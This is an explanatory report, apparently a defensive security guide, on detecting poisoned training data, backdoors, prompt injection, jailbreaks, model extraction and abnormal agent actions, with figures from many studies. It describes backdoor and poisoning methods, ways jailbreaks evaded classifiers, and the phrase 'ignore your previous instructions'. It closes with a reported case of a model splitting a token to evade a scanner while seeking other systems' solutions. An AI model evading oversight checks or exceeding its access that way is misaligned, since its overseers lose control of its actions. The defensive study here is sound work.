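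In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoned inputs had a lower median perplexity than clean ones. A filter for high perplexity, set to flag no more than 5% of clean examples, caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none of those with a trigger based on meaning, whereas flagging 5% of all examples at random would catch 5% of the poisoned ones on average.

The same paper tried filtering by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the recorded answer, after training on the poisoned data. The filter treated high loss as a sign of poisoning, but its ROC AUC was 2.9% on one dataset and 0% on two others. A value of 0% means that every poisoned example had a lower loss than every clean one, so a filter for unusually low loss would have separated them perfectly. The paper acknowledges that poisoned examples tend to have lower loss. A defender who hasn't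 seen the attack doesn't know whether to look for high or low loss, though checking for both would take little extra work.

Filters that developers use to clean web data are no better at spotting wrong content. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI use to feed deliberately faulty text and code to web crawlers. They found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of its code samples. A public filtering pipeline removed only 6.4% of the samples (the true positive rate), while also removing 5% of real code (the false positive rate). A trivial change in punctuation raised the share of another tool's output that survived filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%.

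Zhang and colleagues also found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training. This shows that such documents can get into training data, but not that any model has a backdoor, since faulty code doesn't teach a model to respond to a secret trigger.

### Using the trained model to find the poison

Training on poisoned data can make the poison easier to see. As an image classifier processes a photograph, it computes successive lists of numbers, called representations, and the later ones reflect the features that matter for its answer. In a class with a backdoor, the trigger alone determines the answer, so training tends to strengthen the trigger's trace in these numbers. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a method for removing poisoned examples:

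1. Train the model on the suspect data.
2. Collect the representations of all examples with one label.
3. Subtract their mean from each of them.
4. Find the direction v in which the results vary most.
5. Give each example a score of ((representation − mean) · v)², which is its squared projection on that direction.
6. Remove the highest scorers, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples that the team considers possible.
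7. Do the same for every other label, then retrain from scratch on the remaining data.

Suppose the retailer's photograph model represented each picture with only two numbers. Among the pictures labelled "real damage", four clean ones are at (1, 0), four clean ones are at (−1, 0), and two poisoned ones are at (1, 5) and (−1, 5). The mean is (0, 1). After the team subtracts it, the first number is always 1 or −1, while the second is −1 for clean pictures and 4 for poisoned ones. The second number varies more, so each picture's score is the square of that number, which is 1 for clean pictures and 16 for poisoned ones. If the team expects at most two poisoned pictures, it removes the three with the highest scores, which are both poisoned pictures and one clean one.

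Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, each with 5,000 training images. They mainly used a ResNet, a standard image classifier. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a class, each marked with a pixel, an X or an L. In the main results, the backdoor worked on 74% to 99.9% of marked test images before the cleaning. Afterwards, its success rate was within one percentage point of that for a network trained on clean data. In the worst case, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but the success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%.

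These numbers depend on how common the poison is. If ε is the poisoned share of a class and σ² is an upper limit on the variance in any direction, the proof guarantees separation when:

distance between the poisoned and clean means ≥ σ × √(6/ε)

This distance is about 11σ when 5% of the class is poisoned and 77σ when 0.1% is. The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, and the method may work at shorter distances, but rarer poison has to differ more from the clean data.

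Activation clustering also uses representations, in this case the activations of the last hidden layer. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) compressed these activations to ten numbers per example and split each class into two clusters. Splitting always produces two clusters, so they also needed to decide whether one of them was poisoned. The most reliable test was to retrain without the suspect cluster and use the new model to classify that cluster. Because the new model had not been trained on the trigger, it classified most poisoned examples by their real content, which contradicted their false labels.

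Chen and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, with 10% to 33% of the attacked class poisoned. The clustering separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy on the digits and 100% on the other two datasets, compared with 58.6% when clustering the raw pixels of the digits. The poisoned reviews were positive reviews labelled as negative, each ending in the made-up signature "travelerthehorse". The most prominent words in one cluster of 479 reviews included "good", "fun" and the signature, so a person could quickly recognise the attack.

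Spectral signatures need a guess at the amount of poison, and they remove examples even from a clean dataset. Activation clustering avoids both problems but has to tell a poisoned cluster from a natural one. Later work found attacks that neither method was designed for:

- In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images had correct labels and no visible trigger. Spectral signatures flagged 135 of 800 images but found none of the 100 poisoned ones in most tests, even though the researchers had told the method which class to search.
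- *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clustering of representations separates the groups poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10.
- *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that activation clustering's separation scores overlapped for clean sets and sets with backdoor images. These backdoors had arisen in normal training, though, so there was no poison to strengthen their trace.

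Attackers can also succeed with less poisoned data than these tests used. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which re-examined the method for models that process program code, found that every attack configuration tested succeeded completely, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

Both methods sort examples by label, but a model that writes text has no fixed set of labels. Newer methods instead measure how each example affects training. *GradSentry* (2026) computes each example's gradient, the adjustment it would make to the model's parameters, and reports that adjustments from poisoned examples are spread more evenly over many directions than those from clean examples. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) found that poisoned pairs of documents and summaries had an abnormally large influence on a summarising model.

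These results are more encouraging than those of the text filters, but they come from the methods' own developers and concern fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a fairly small dataset. Computing a gradient for every example can take a lot of memory, and GradSentry's developers haven't tested it on pretraining, the first and much larger stage, in which a model learns from web text. (Testers can also search a finished model for signs of poison, for example by comparing its answers with those of the model it started from, as *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) does.)

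### How many poisoned documents are enough

Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker must control a certain percentage of its training data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team was mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

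The researchers pretrained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. At each of the four sizes, they trained some models on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common ratio, so larger models were trained on more text. At the two smallest sizes, they also trained models on half and on double that amount. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data. Each contained the start of an ordinary document, then a trigger, then gibberish. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

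The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. A separate fine-tuning experiment planted a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

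Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour to plant, and Anthropic's summary limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed that a backdoor making an agent run an attacker's command can survive this training, but their strongest results required poisoning 0.1% of the text, a share about 600 times larger.

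The number of poisoned documents an attack needs also varies. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and how far its training has progressed. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), clean data weakened the effect of 500 poisoned examples once a typical batch (the group of examples processed together) contained less than one of them. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the planted behaviour peaked at a rate of 42% to 62% in each run, however much clean data the researchers added, up to 400,000 examples.

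These findings undermine the NSA's suggestion to add clean data so that it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. The guidance limits this to cases with few poisoned examples, but 250 among millions of documents is few, and the extra clean text in the 2025 study didn't prevent the backdoor.

### What a random audit can find

Suppose 250 of 10 million documents are poisoned and a team reads a random sample. The chance that n documents include at least one poisoned one is approximately:

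1 − e^(−n × 250 / 10,000,000)

For a sample of 10,000, this is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22%. To reach 95%, the team must read about 120,000 documents, which would include three poisoned ones on average. At one minute per document, that takes 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

The reviewer also has to recognise the poisoned documents. This is easy when a document ends in hundreds of random words, but much harder when it reads like an ordinary forum answer. The table gives the approximate sample size needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one of 250 poisoned documents.

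| Share of poisoned documents that the reviewer recognises | Sample from 10 million web documents | Sample from 200,000 support conversations |
|---|---|---|
| All | 120,000 | 2,400 |
| Half | 240,000 | 4,800 |
| One in ten | 1,200,000 | 24,000 |

The retailer could read 2,400 conversations in a week, so a manual audit is realistic for a fine-tuning dataset but hardly for web text. Provenance records can reduce the work further. If the team has good reason to think that any poison must be among 20,000 conversations from new accounts, a reviewer who recognises every poisoned conversation needs to read a sample of only about 240.

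Finding no poisoned documents in a random sample is weak evidence that the whole dataset is clean. If 0.03% of the documents were poisoned, a sample of 10,000 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. A clean sample of that size therefore can't rule out 3,000 poisoned documents among the 10 million, which is twelve times as many as the attack needed.

False alarms matter less for an automatic filter than for an auditor, because deleting a harmless document does little harm. Suppose a filter deletes 80% of the poisoned documents and 1% of everything else. It would delete about 100,000 harmless documents to remove 200 poisoned ones. That would be far too many false alarms for people to investigate, but the filter might still be good enough for cleaning the data, because only 50 poisoned documents would remain, and 100 were too few for the attack to work in the 2025 study. But an attacker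 who expected this filter could plant 1,250 documents instead of 250, so that about 250 would remain after filtering, and the text filters tested above removed far less than 80% of the poison.

### Documents fetched at answer time

The retailer's assistant also uses documents that were never in its training data, such as the returns policy. These documents are kept in a retrieval store, a collection that software searches for passages to give the model. An attacker can change the store after all checks on the training data have finished, and a single edited page can affect answers immediately. The retailer can undo the damage by restoring the page, whereas removing poison from a trained model may mean retraining it.

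Checking provenance works very well for documents the company writes itself. The retailer approves each version of its returns policy, signs the hash, and has the search software reject any page that doesn't match. This would stop an intruder who can edit the page but can't sign the new hash.

An old version may still pass a signature check because its signature is valid. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) studied documents that are genuine but out of date. GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI, answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly without documents, depending on the subject. Outdated documents overrode its answers in 74 of 83 medical cases and 12 of 46 legal ones. The retailer should therefore record when each version expires. Otherwise, an attacker could restore last year's more generous refund rules without forging anything.

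Some document stores include product reviews or web pages that nobody has approved, so the retailer has to rely on statistics to check them. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) surveyed five detection methods, including measuring how far each document's embedding lies from the collection's average and looking for rare words. How well they work depends on the collection. For example, words such as "bypass" and "injection" stand out among kettle reviews but not in a security manual. The paper treats these results as exploratory and favors changing the search itself to hybrid retrieval, which usually combines matching by meaning with matching by keywords.

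Attackers often tune a document to the embedding model that the search software uses. *TRIS* (2026) therefore embeds the fetched documents again with a different model and drops those outside the largest group. This step keeps every document if there is no clear majority, and an attacker's documents could form the majority on an obscure question.

Perplexity filters catch only crude attacks here too. In *MIRAGE* (2025), documents optimised word by word using an older method had a median log-perplexity of nearly 5, compared with about 1 for harmless documents. The paper's own poisoned documents also scored about 1, and a language model judge classified them as safe.

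### Provenance or statistics

Provenance checks and statistical detectors miss different kinds of tampering. A hash check detects any change to an approved file, however small, and rarely raises a false alarm. It can't detect poison submitted by people who are allowed to contribute, such as customers, reviewers and commenters. Statistical methods can examine what those people wrote, but in published results they work mainly when the poison is plentiful, mislabelled or badly written.

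For most companies, it is therefore better to spend first on data provenance and on limiting how much any one source can contribute. Suppose the retailer trains only on conversations from accounts with a paid order and takes at most five from each. Planting 250 poisoned conversations would then require 50 paying accounts, which costs the attacker money and leaves payment records. These limits work even if nobody can recognise the poisoned conversations by reading them. However, requiring a paid order would exclude some honest customers, particularly those who wrote before buying anything, and the assistant might get worse at answering their questions.

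Statistical checks are still worth running on the remaining conversations, since the dataset is small enough for methods such as GradSentry. But the retailer can't run any of these checks on the text its supplier used for pretraining. NSA recommends asking suppliers to certify that their models are free from known compromised data, but admits that it is currently impractical to prescribe precise methods for filtering data at web scale. A supplier could sign such a certificate in good faith and still sell a model with a backdoor, because the certificate covers only known poison.

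## Detecting attacks in a model's queries and answers

The retailer can inspect every message that reaches the assistant and every answer that leaves it, whatever the supplier's model contains. The retailer's software can hold a message, a receipt or an answer until a detector has scored it.

### Four kinds of detector

| Detector | What it reads | Added computing cost | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
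| Rules | The characters of a text | Almost none | The attacker rewords or translates the text |
| Text classifier | A message, an answer or both | One run of a small model | The text is unlike its training examples |
| Language model as judge | The text, plus instructions and the customer's request | One run of a larger model | Results change with the wording of the instructions |
| Probe | The protected model's internal activations | Almost none | The input is much longer than its training examples, or different in some other way |

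A rule searches for a fixed pattern, such as "ignore your previous instructions". An analyst can see exactly why a rule fired, but a rule for that phrase would miss the same instruction in Polish, and a slightly looser rule would flag a customer who writes "ignore my previous message, I found the receipt". The baseline detector in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) has 26 pattern checks.

A text classifier learns from labelled examples and gives each new text a score. It can detect attacks that don't repeat any known phrase, but it often misclassifies harmless text about attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested three classifiers with F1 scores above 0.96 on familiar data (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1). All three flagged a substantial share of harmless security-related inputs. Raising the threshold didn't solve this, because roughly a third of the wrongly blocked inputs had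 received an attack probability above 90%. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), an off-the-shelf detector called LLM Guard caught no attacks at a 1% false positive rate when the harmless prompts contained attack-like language.

A judge is a general language model that is asked a question such as "Does this receipt try to make the assistant do something the customer didn't ask for?" It needs no training examples. But *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested four wordings of the question with a Llama model, which caught between 11% and 93% of hidden instructions depending on the wording. The false positive rate was 1.4% for the wording that caught the fewest and 18.9% for the one that caught the most, so the wording partly acted as a threshold that nobody had deliberately set.

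Probes need access to the model's internals. The retailer could add one to a model it runs on its own machines, but only the supplier can do so for a model the retailer accesses through an API.

### How a linear probe works

As a language model processes a text, it computes a list of activations for every token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

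score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Real probes use thousands of activations per token, but suppose one used only two, with weights of 1.5 and −1, and b were −1. A token with activations 2 and 1 would score 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, which corresponds to a probability of 73%.

To train the probe, a team collects conversations that it has labelled harmful or harmless, runs them through the protected model and saves the activations. Each of the probe's predictions, p, gets a penalty of −ln(p) if the conversation is harmful or −ln(1 − p) if it is harmless. The training software starts with arbitrary values for the probe's weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the average penalty. The protected model doesn't change.

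Each label describes a whole conversation, but the probe has to decide while the model is still answering. Two conversations can start with the same harmless sentences before one turns harmful. Simple training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm for the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) made two changes to deal with this problem.

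First, they averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens. For example, with a window of four tokens, scores of −3, −2, 5 and −3 average −0.75, which corresponds to a probability of 32%, so one odd token doesn't raise an alarm. Consistently high scores of 2, 3, 2 and 3 average 2.5, or 92%. Second, they weighted the penalty at each position in proportion to e^score. If the averages in a harmful conversation are −3, −3, −3 and 2, the last position gets 98% of the weight, so training hardly penalises the probe for calling the opening harmless. In a harmless conversation, the same weighting puts most of the penalty on the position with the highest score, where a false alarm is most likely.

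The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, or 21,000 times as many.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's system for stopping jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted topics, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes training examples for each topic, and software translates and rephrases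 them and combines them with known jailbreaks. One classifier trained on these examples checks what the user sends, and a second scores the answer at every token and can stop it midway.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got the model to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed, but only because a software bug let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the answer.

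That early version refused substantially more requests than later ones. Sharma and colleagues tested a newer version automatically, and the protected model refused over 95% of the test jailbreaks, compared with 14% without classifiers. The newer version increased refusals in live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of attacks were on the early version, so the results don't show that a system with only a 0.38-point increase in refusals withstood them.

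Further testing at Anthropic found that attackers could evade the classifiers by scattering a forbidden request among harmless material, or by getting the model to disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the question. These tricks also lowered the model's accuracy on a set of hard science questions, from 74% to 32% with one such jailbreak and to 49% with another. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question, and then looked for ways to reduce the computation it needed.

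| System | Computing cost compared with the older design | Serious jailbreaks per million test queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

In the final system, a linear probe monitors all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining the two worked better than either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. If the older design added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the new one adds less than 1%, but this is a rough estimate because the two papers measured different versions.

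The paper compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic when it was rerun for the paper, so most of that improvement didn't come from the final design. The evidence for better protection is also weaker than it looks in the table. Testers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the older system's rate, they would have found an average of 3.7 in that many attempts, and would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time.

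Some of the refused requests were probably real attacks, so the false positive rate in live traffic was at most about 0.05%. The true positive rate is unknown, because nobody labelled the requests that got through. The nearest substitute is the result on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, of which around 1.4% succeeded against the best probe alone. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

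### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks by applying probes to the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because people who defend computers ask very similar questions. The probes used only the user's input, not the model's answer.

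A probe that averages over the whole input works badly when the input is long. If 200 harmful tokens score 5 each and the other 899,800 score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as with no attack. Taking the highest single score avoids this problem, but then any one of the hundreds of thousands of tokens in a long harmless input can cause a false alarm. One probe of this type caught every attack in long inputs but also flagged 82% of the harmless long inputs. The researchers selected a design that calculates a weighted average for every run of ten tokens and uses the highest.

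| | Simple averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False positive rate** | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long inputs | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **True positive rate** | | | |
| Short attacks | 86% | 91% | 91% |
| Attacks in long inputs | 1% | 97% | 94% |
| Attacks spread over several messages | 37% | 74% | 86% |
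| Known jailbreaks | 30% | 98% | 91% |
| Attacks that a model had rewritten as stories | 52% | 58% | 79% |

The selected probe is about as good as the judge overall and costs over 10,000 times less, but it does much worse on attacks rewritten as stories, which its training data didn't include. Letting the probe decide the clear cases and sending the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. Training a different probe directly on long inputs also solved the length problem, but made training 22 times as expensive.

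Google has used these findings in probes that now protect Gemini products. The rates in the table come from test sets, and the ordinary requests were all about coding, so the 0.7% can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.05% of live traffic. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

### Prompt-injection detectors on unfamiliar data

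Anthropic and Google built these detectors to stop users from misusing a model. The retailer also needs to protect its customers from text that strangers plant in receipts, reviews and product listings. Liu (2026) compared fifteen detectors for such text in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, most of them freely available models with 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

Liu built two test sets from simulations of AI agents at work. AgentDojo covers office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, while τ-bench covers customer service for a retailer and an airline. Both come with the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu first replayed these calls without any attack to collect tool results that were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted known attacks, replayed the same calls and labelled every result that changed as an attack. In τ-bench, the attacks were in product names, which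 a marketplace seller would write. The third test set, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions.

The first two columns below show false positive rates at each detector's default threshold. The other three show true positive rates after Liu set the threshold to give 1% false positives on that test set.

| Detector | False positives, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench |
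|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

A buyer who looked only at BIPIA results would choose PIGuard, which caught almost nothing in AgentDojo. Rankings on the two test sets were almost uncorrelated (0.01, where 1 would mean the same order). PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 BIPIA inputs. The attacks in Liu's test were new to it, but they came from the same source as those inputs and appeared in the same kinds of text.

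PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the product records containing those attacks and 55.8% of the records containing the other nine. Learning an attack's wording therefore didn't help when the surrounding text was different. Horizon-Labs did best on both simulations. It was trained on documents and tool results with planted instructions, none of which overlapped with the attacks in the test.

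False alarms can stop an agent from finishing its task. PIGuard gave the harmless message "Password updated." an attack score of 1.00. Another detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30.1% of the harmless tool results in AgentDojo. This would have interrupted 69.1% of the tasks, because a task needs three or four tool results on average and one false alarm is enough to interrupt it. Formatting sometimes causes false alarms. Removing the field names from AgentDojo records cut PIGuard's false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in the attacks it caught at its default threshold.

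The two judges, which had 7 and 8 billion parameters and were given the user's request, caught between 54% and 78% of attacks in the simulations. The best classifiers caught more and used much less computation. Every detector except PIGuard also missed most of the BIPIA attacks whose instructions were unrelated to the user's task. Liu tried only one wording of the question given to the judges, and *When Benchmarks Lie* suggests that another wording could have changed their results a lot.

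Liu's single-author preprint uses simulated records and fixed attacks, and it sets each threshold on the same harmless data used for the test, which makes the detectors look better than they are. Still, its main warning fits the other evidence. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, ProtectAI v2 caught only 8% of hidden instructions with a 4.2% false positive rate, while a detector from Deepset caught nearly every attack but also flagged 82.4% of harmless texts. Before buying a detector, the retailer should at least run it on its own order records to measure the false positive rate. This check doesn't require any attacks, and false positive rates were fairly consistent between the two simulations.

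Length limits need checking too. Most of the detectors in Liu's comparison have a limit of between 512 and 2,048 tokens per input, and the software cuts off anything beyond that unless someone has set it up to split long texts. An instruction at the end of a long receipt might never reach the detector.

Research on detecting crafted images, such as altered photographs of damaged goods, had a similar problem earlier. Many early detectors caught the altered images they were tested on but failed when attackers took the detector into account. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues noted in *PRADA* (2018) that no effective defence protected against all such attacks. This history is a good reason to test any detector against people who know how it works.

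### Detecting model extraction from distances between queries

Detectors that score each text separately are little help against model extraction, because the evidence is in how the queries relate to each other.

Juuti and colleagues proposed one of the first general tests for this, aimed at image classifiers. At the time, a typical attacker had few real pictures and created more by changing earlier ones by a fixed amount. The test works as follows:

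1. For each new picture from a client, find the distance to the most similar earlier picture to which the model gave the same answer.
2. Once there are more than 100 distances, remove those more than three standard deviations from the mean.
3. Calculate the Shapiro–Wilk statistic W, which is close to 1 when the distances follow a bell curve and lower when they don't.
4. Raise an alarm if W is below a threshold.

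An honest client's pictures vary naturally, and the distances between them roughly follow a bell curve. An attacker's fixed changes repeatedly produce the same distance, which puts a spike in the curve and lowers W.

For a model that recognised handwritten digits, a threshold of 0.96 caught all three attacks tested with no false alarms. It caught two of them within 130 queries and the third after 5,560. Detection was harder for a model that recognised traffic signs. A threshold of 0.87 gave no false alarms but missed one of the four attacks. A threshold of 0.94 caught all four but raised many false alarms about a simulated car that sent successive photographs of the same sign as it approached.

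An attacker can also hide the spike by adding filler queries. Juuti and colleagues found that this took three to ten times as many filler queries as attack queries, so the test at least made copying harder. According to *D-ADD* (2025), which presents a rival defence, PRADA can't detect several later copying methods.

The bigger problem for today's services is that PRADA examines each client separately. It doesn't test clients that have sent fewer than about 100 queries, so an attacker with 24,000 accounts, a realistic number, could send about 2.4 million queries without being tested.

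### Linking accounts that work together

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Each account averaged about 667 exchanges. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but if they lasted a month, each account would have averaged about 22 exchanges a day, fewer than the 40 a day of the ordinary account in the earlier baseline example.

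Accounts differed widely from this average. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. But a baseline for each account would probably have missed many of the other accounts. Anthropic instead describes signals that connect accounts. The DeepSeek accounts had synchronised traffic, identical usage patterns and shared payment methods. Variations of one prompt, harmless in itself, arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts and targeted the same narrow ability. Companies that resell access made detection harder. One of them ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers.

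The retailer could look for the same signals with simple statistics. Suppose two accounts each send queries in 40 different minutes of a day. If they are independent and active at random times, they should share about 40 × 40 / 1,440 = 1.1 minutes. If both belong to people who shop only between 6 and 10 p.m., they should share about 40 × 40 / 240 = 6.7. Thirty shared minutes would be suspicious in either case, but seven would be normal for evening shoppers.

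With 50,000 accounts there are 1.25 billion pairs to compare, so it is easier to start with accounts that share something rare, such as a payment card, and then check their timing and topics. Once the team has linked 300 accounts, it can count their queries together. Forty queries a day is ordinary for one account, but it is unusual for a group to send 12,000 a day that all explore the edge cases of the refund rules.

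Any of these links can be innocent. Families share cards, everyone in an office may share a network address, and a popular shopping app might send the same fixed prompt for all its users. The team should therefore require several independent links before it blocks anyone.

### Later campaigns and disputed claims

*Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses. In its September threat report, Anthropic named seven Chinese companies and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Infobae's article on the threat report, *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), gives enough detail to calculate how active the accounts were.

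| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | about 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | 6 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | 282 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | almost 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 day | about 850, if all were active |

A limit of 200 requests a day would have caught the average Zhipu account but not the average Moonshot account. The content of Moonshot's queries would also have done little to expose them. According to Anthropic, Moonshot was secretly forwarding requests to Claude from customers of its own Kimi models, who had written them for ordinary reasons. The Alibaba accounts were easier to link to one another. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that they all used the same prompt to extract Claude's reasoning, which let Anthropic attribute the activity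 to a single coordinated effort.

A campaign can also spread across several providers, each of which has only part of the evidence. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) therefore advises model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare their records. It also recommends looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and subscriptions with far more use than one person could generate. The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. This is risky because a customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why.

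Anthropic made all the attributions in its reports itself. It says it identified the three companies in the February report "with high confidence" from network addresses, request metadata and other technical traces, in some cases with confirmation from industry partners. But it hasn't published the underlying data, and it competes with the companies it accuses. It also uses the February case to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported.

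The US agencies named six companies, five of which are also among Anthropic's seven. This overlap gives the accusations some support, but the advisory has at least one inconsistency in its dates. It lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much China's wider AI sector depends on distillation.

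China has publicly rejected the claims and threatened countermeasures if the US uses them to "contain" its developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The American companies also face a charge of hypocrisy. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that many people accuse them of training their own models on other people's data without permission. That accusation bears on whether "theft" is the right word for the copying, but not on whether the copying happened.

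Tom's Hardware also reports that foreign developers have been buying logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. The buyers never contact the provider, and activity on the accounts looks normal because their owners are ordinary customers. A better classifier or a better way of linking accounts would therefore not detect the copying.

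## Detecting abnormal actions by AI agents

An AI agent can do harm through a series of actions that would each pass inspection. Suppose the retailer also runs a coding agent, which maintains the website by reading and editing files, running tests and downloading software. The agent sometimes has a good reason to open a file of passwords or to contact an outside server. If it does one straight after the other while working on a ticket about the colour of a button, somebody should investigate. A detector that scores each message or action separately can't detect this combination.

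OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, designed to work unsupervised for very long periods, that tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been set. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it contained an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two pieces and rejoined them at runtime, so the scanner did not detect it. Each step looked acceptable by itself, but anyone reading the full record would have discovered the evasion, because the model had written, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was trying to get around the scanner.

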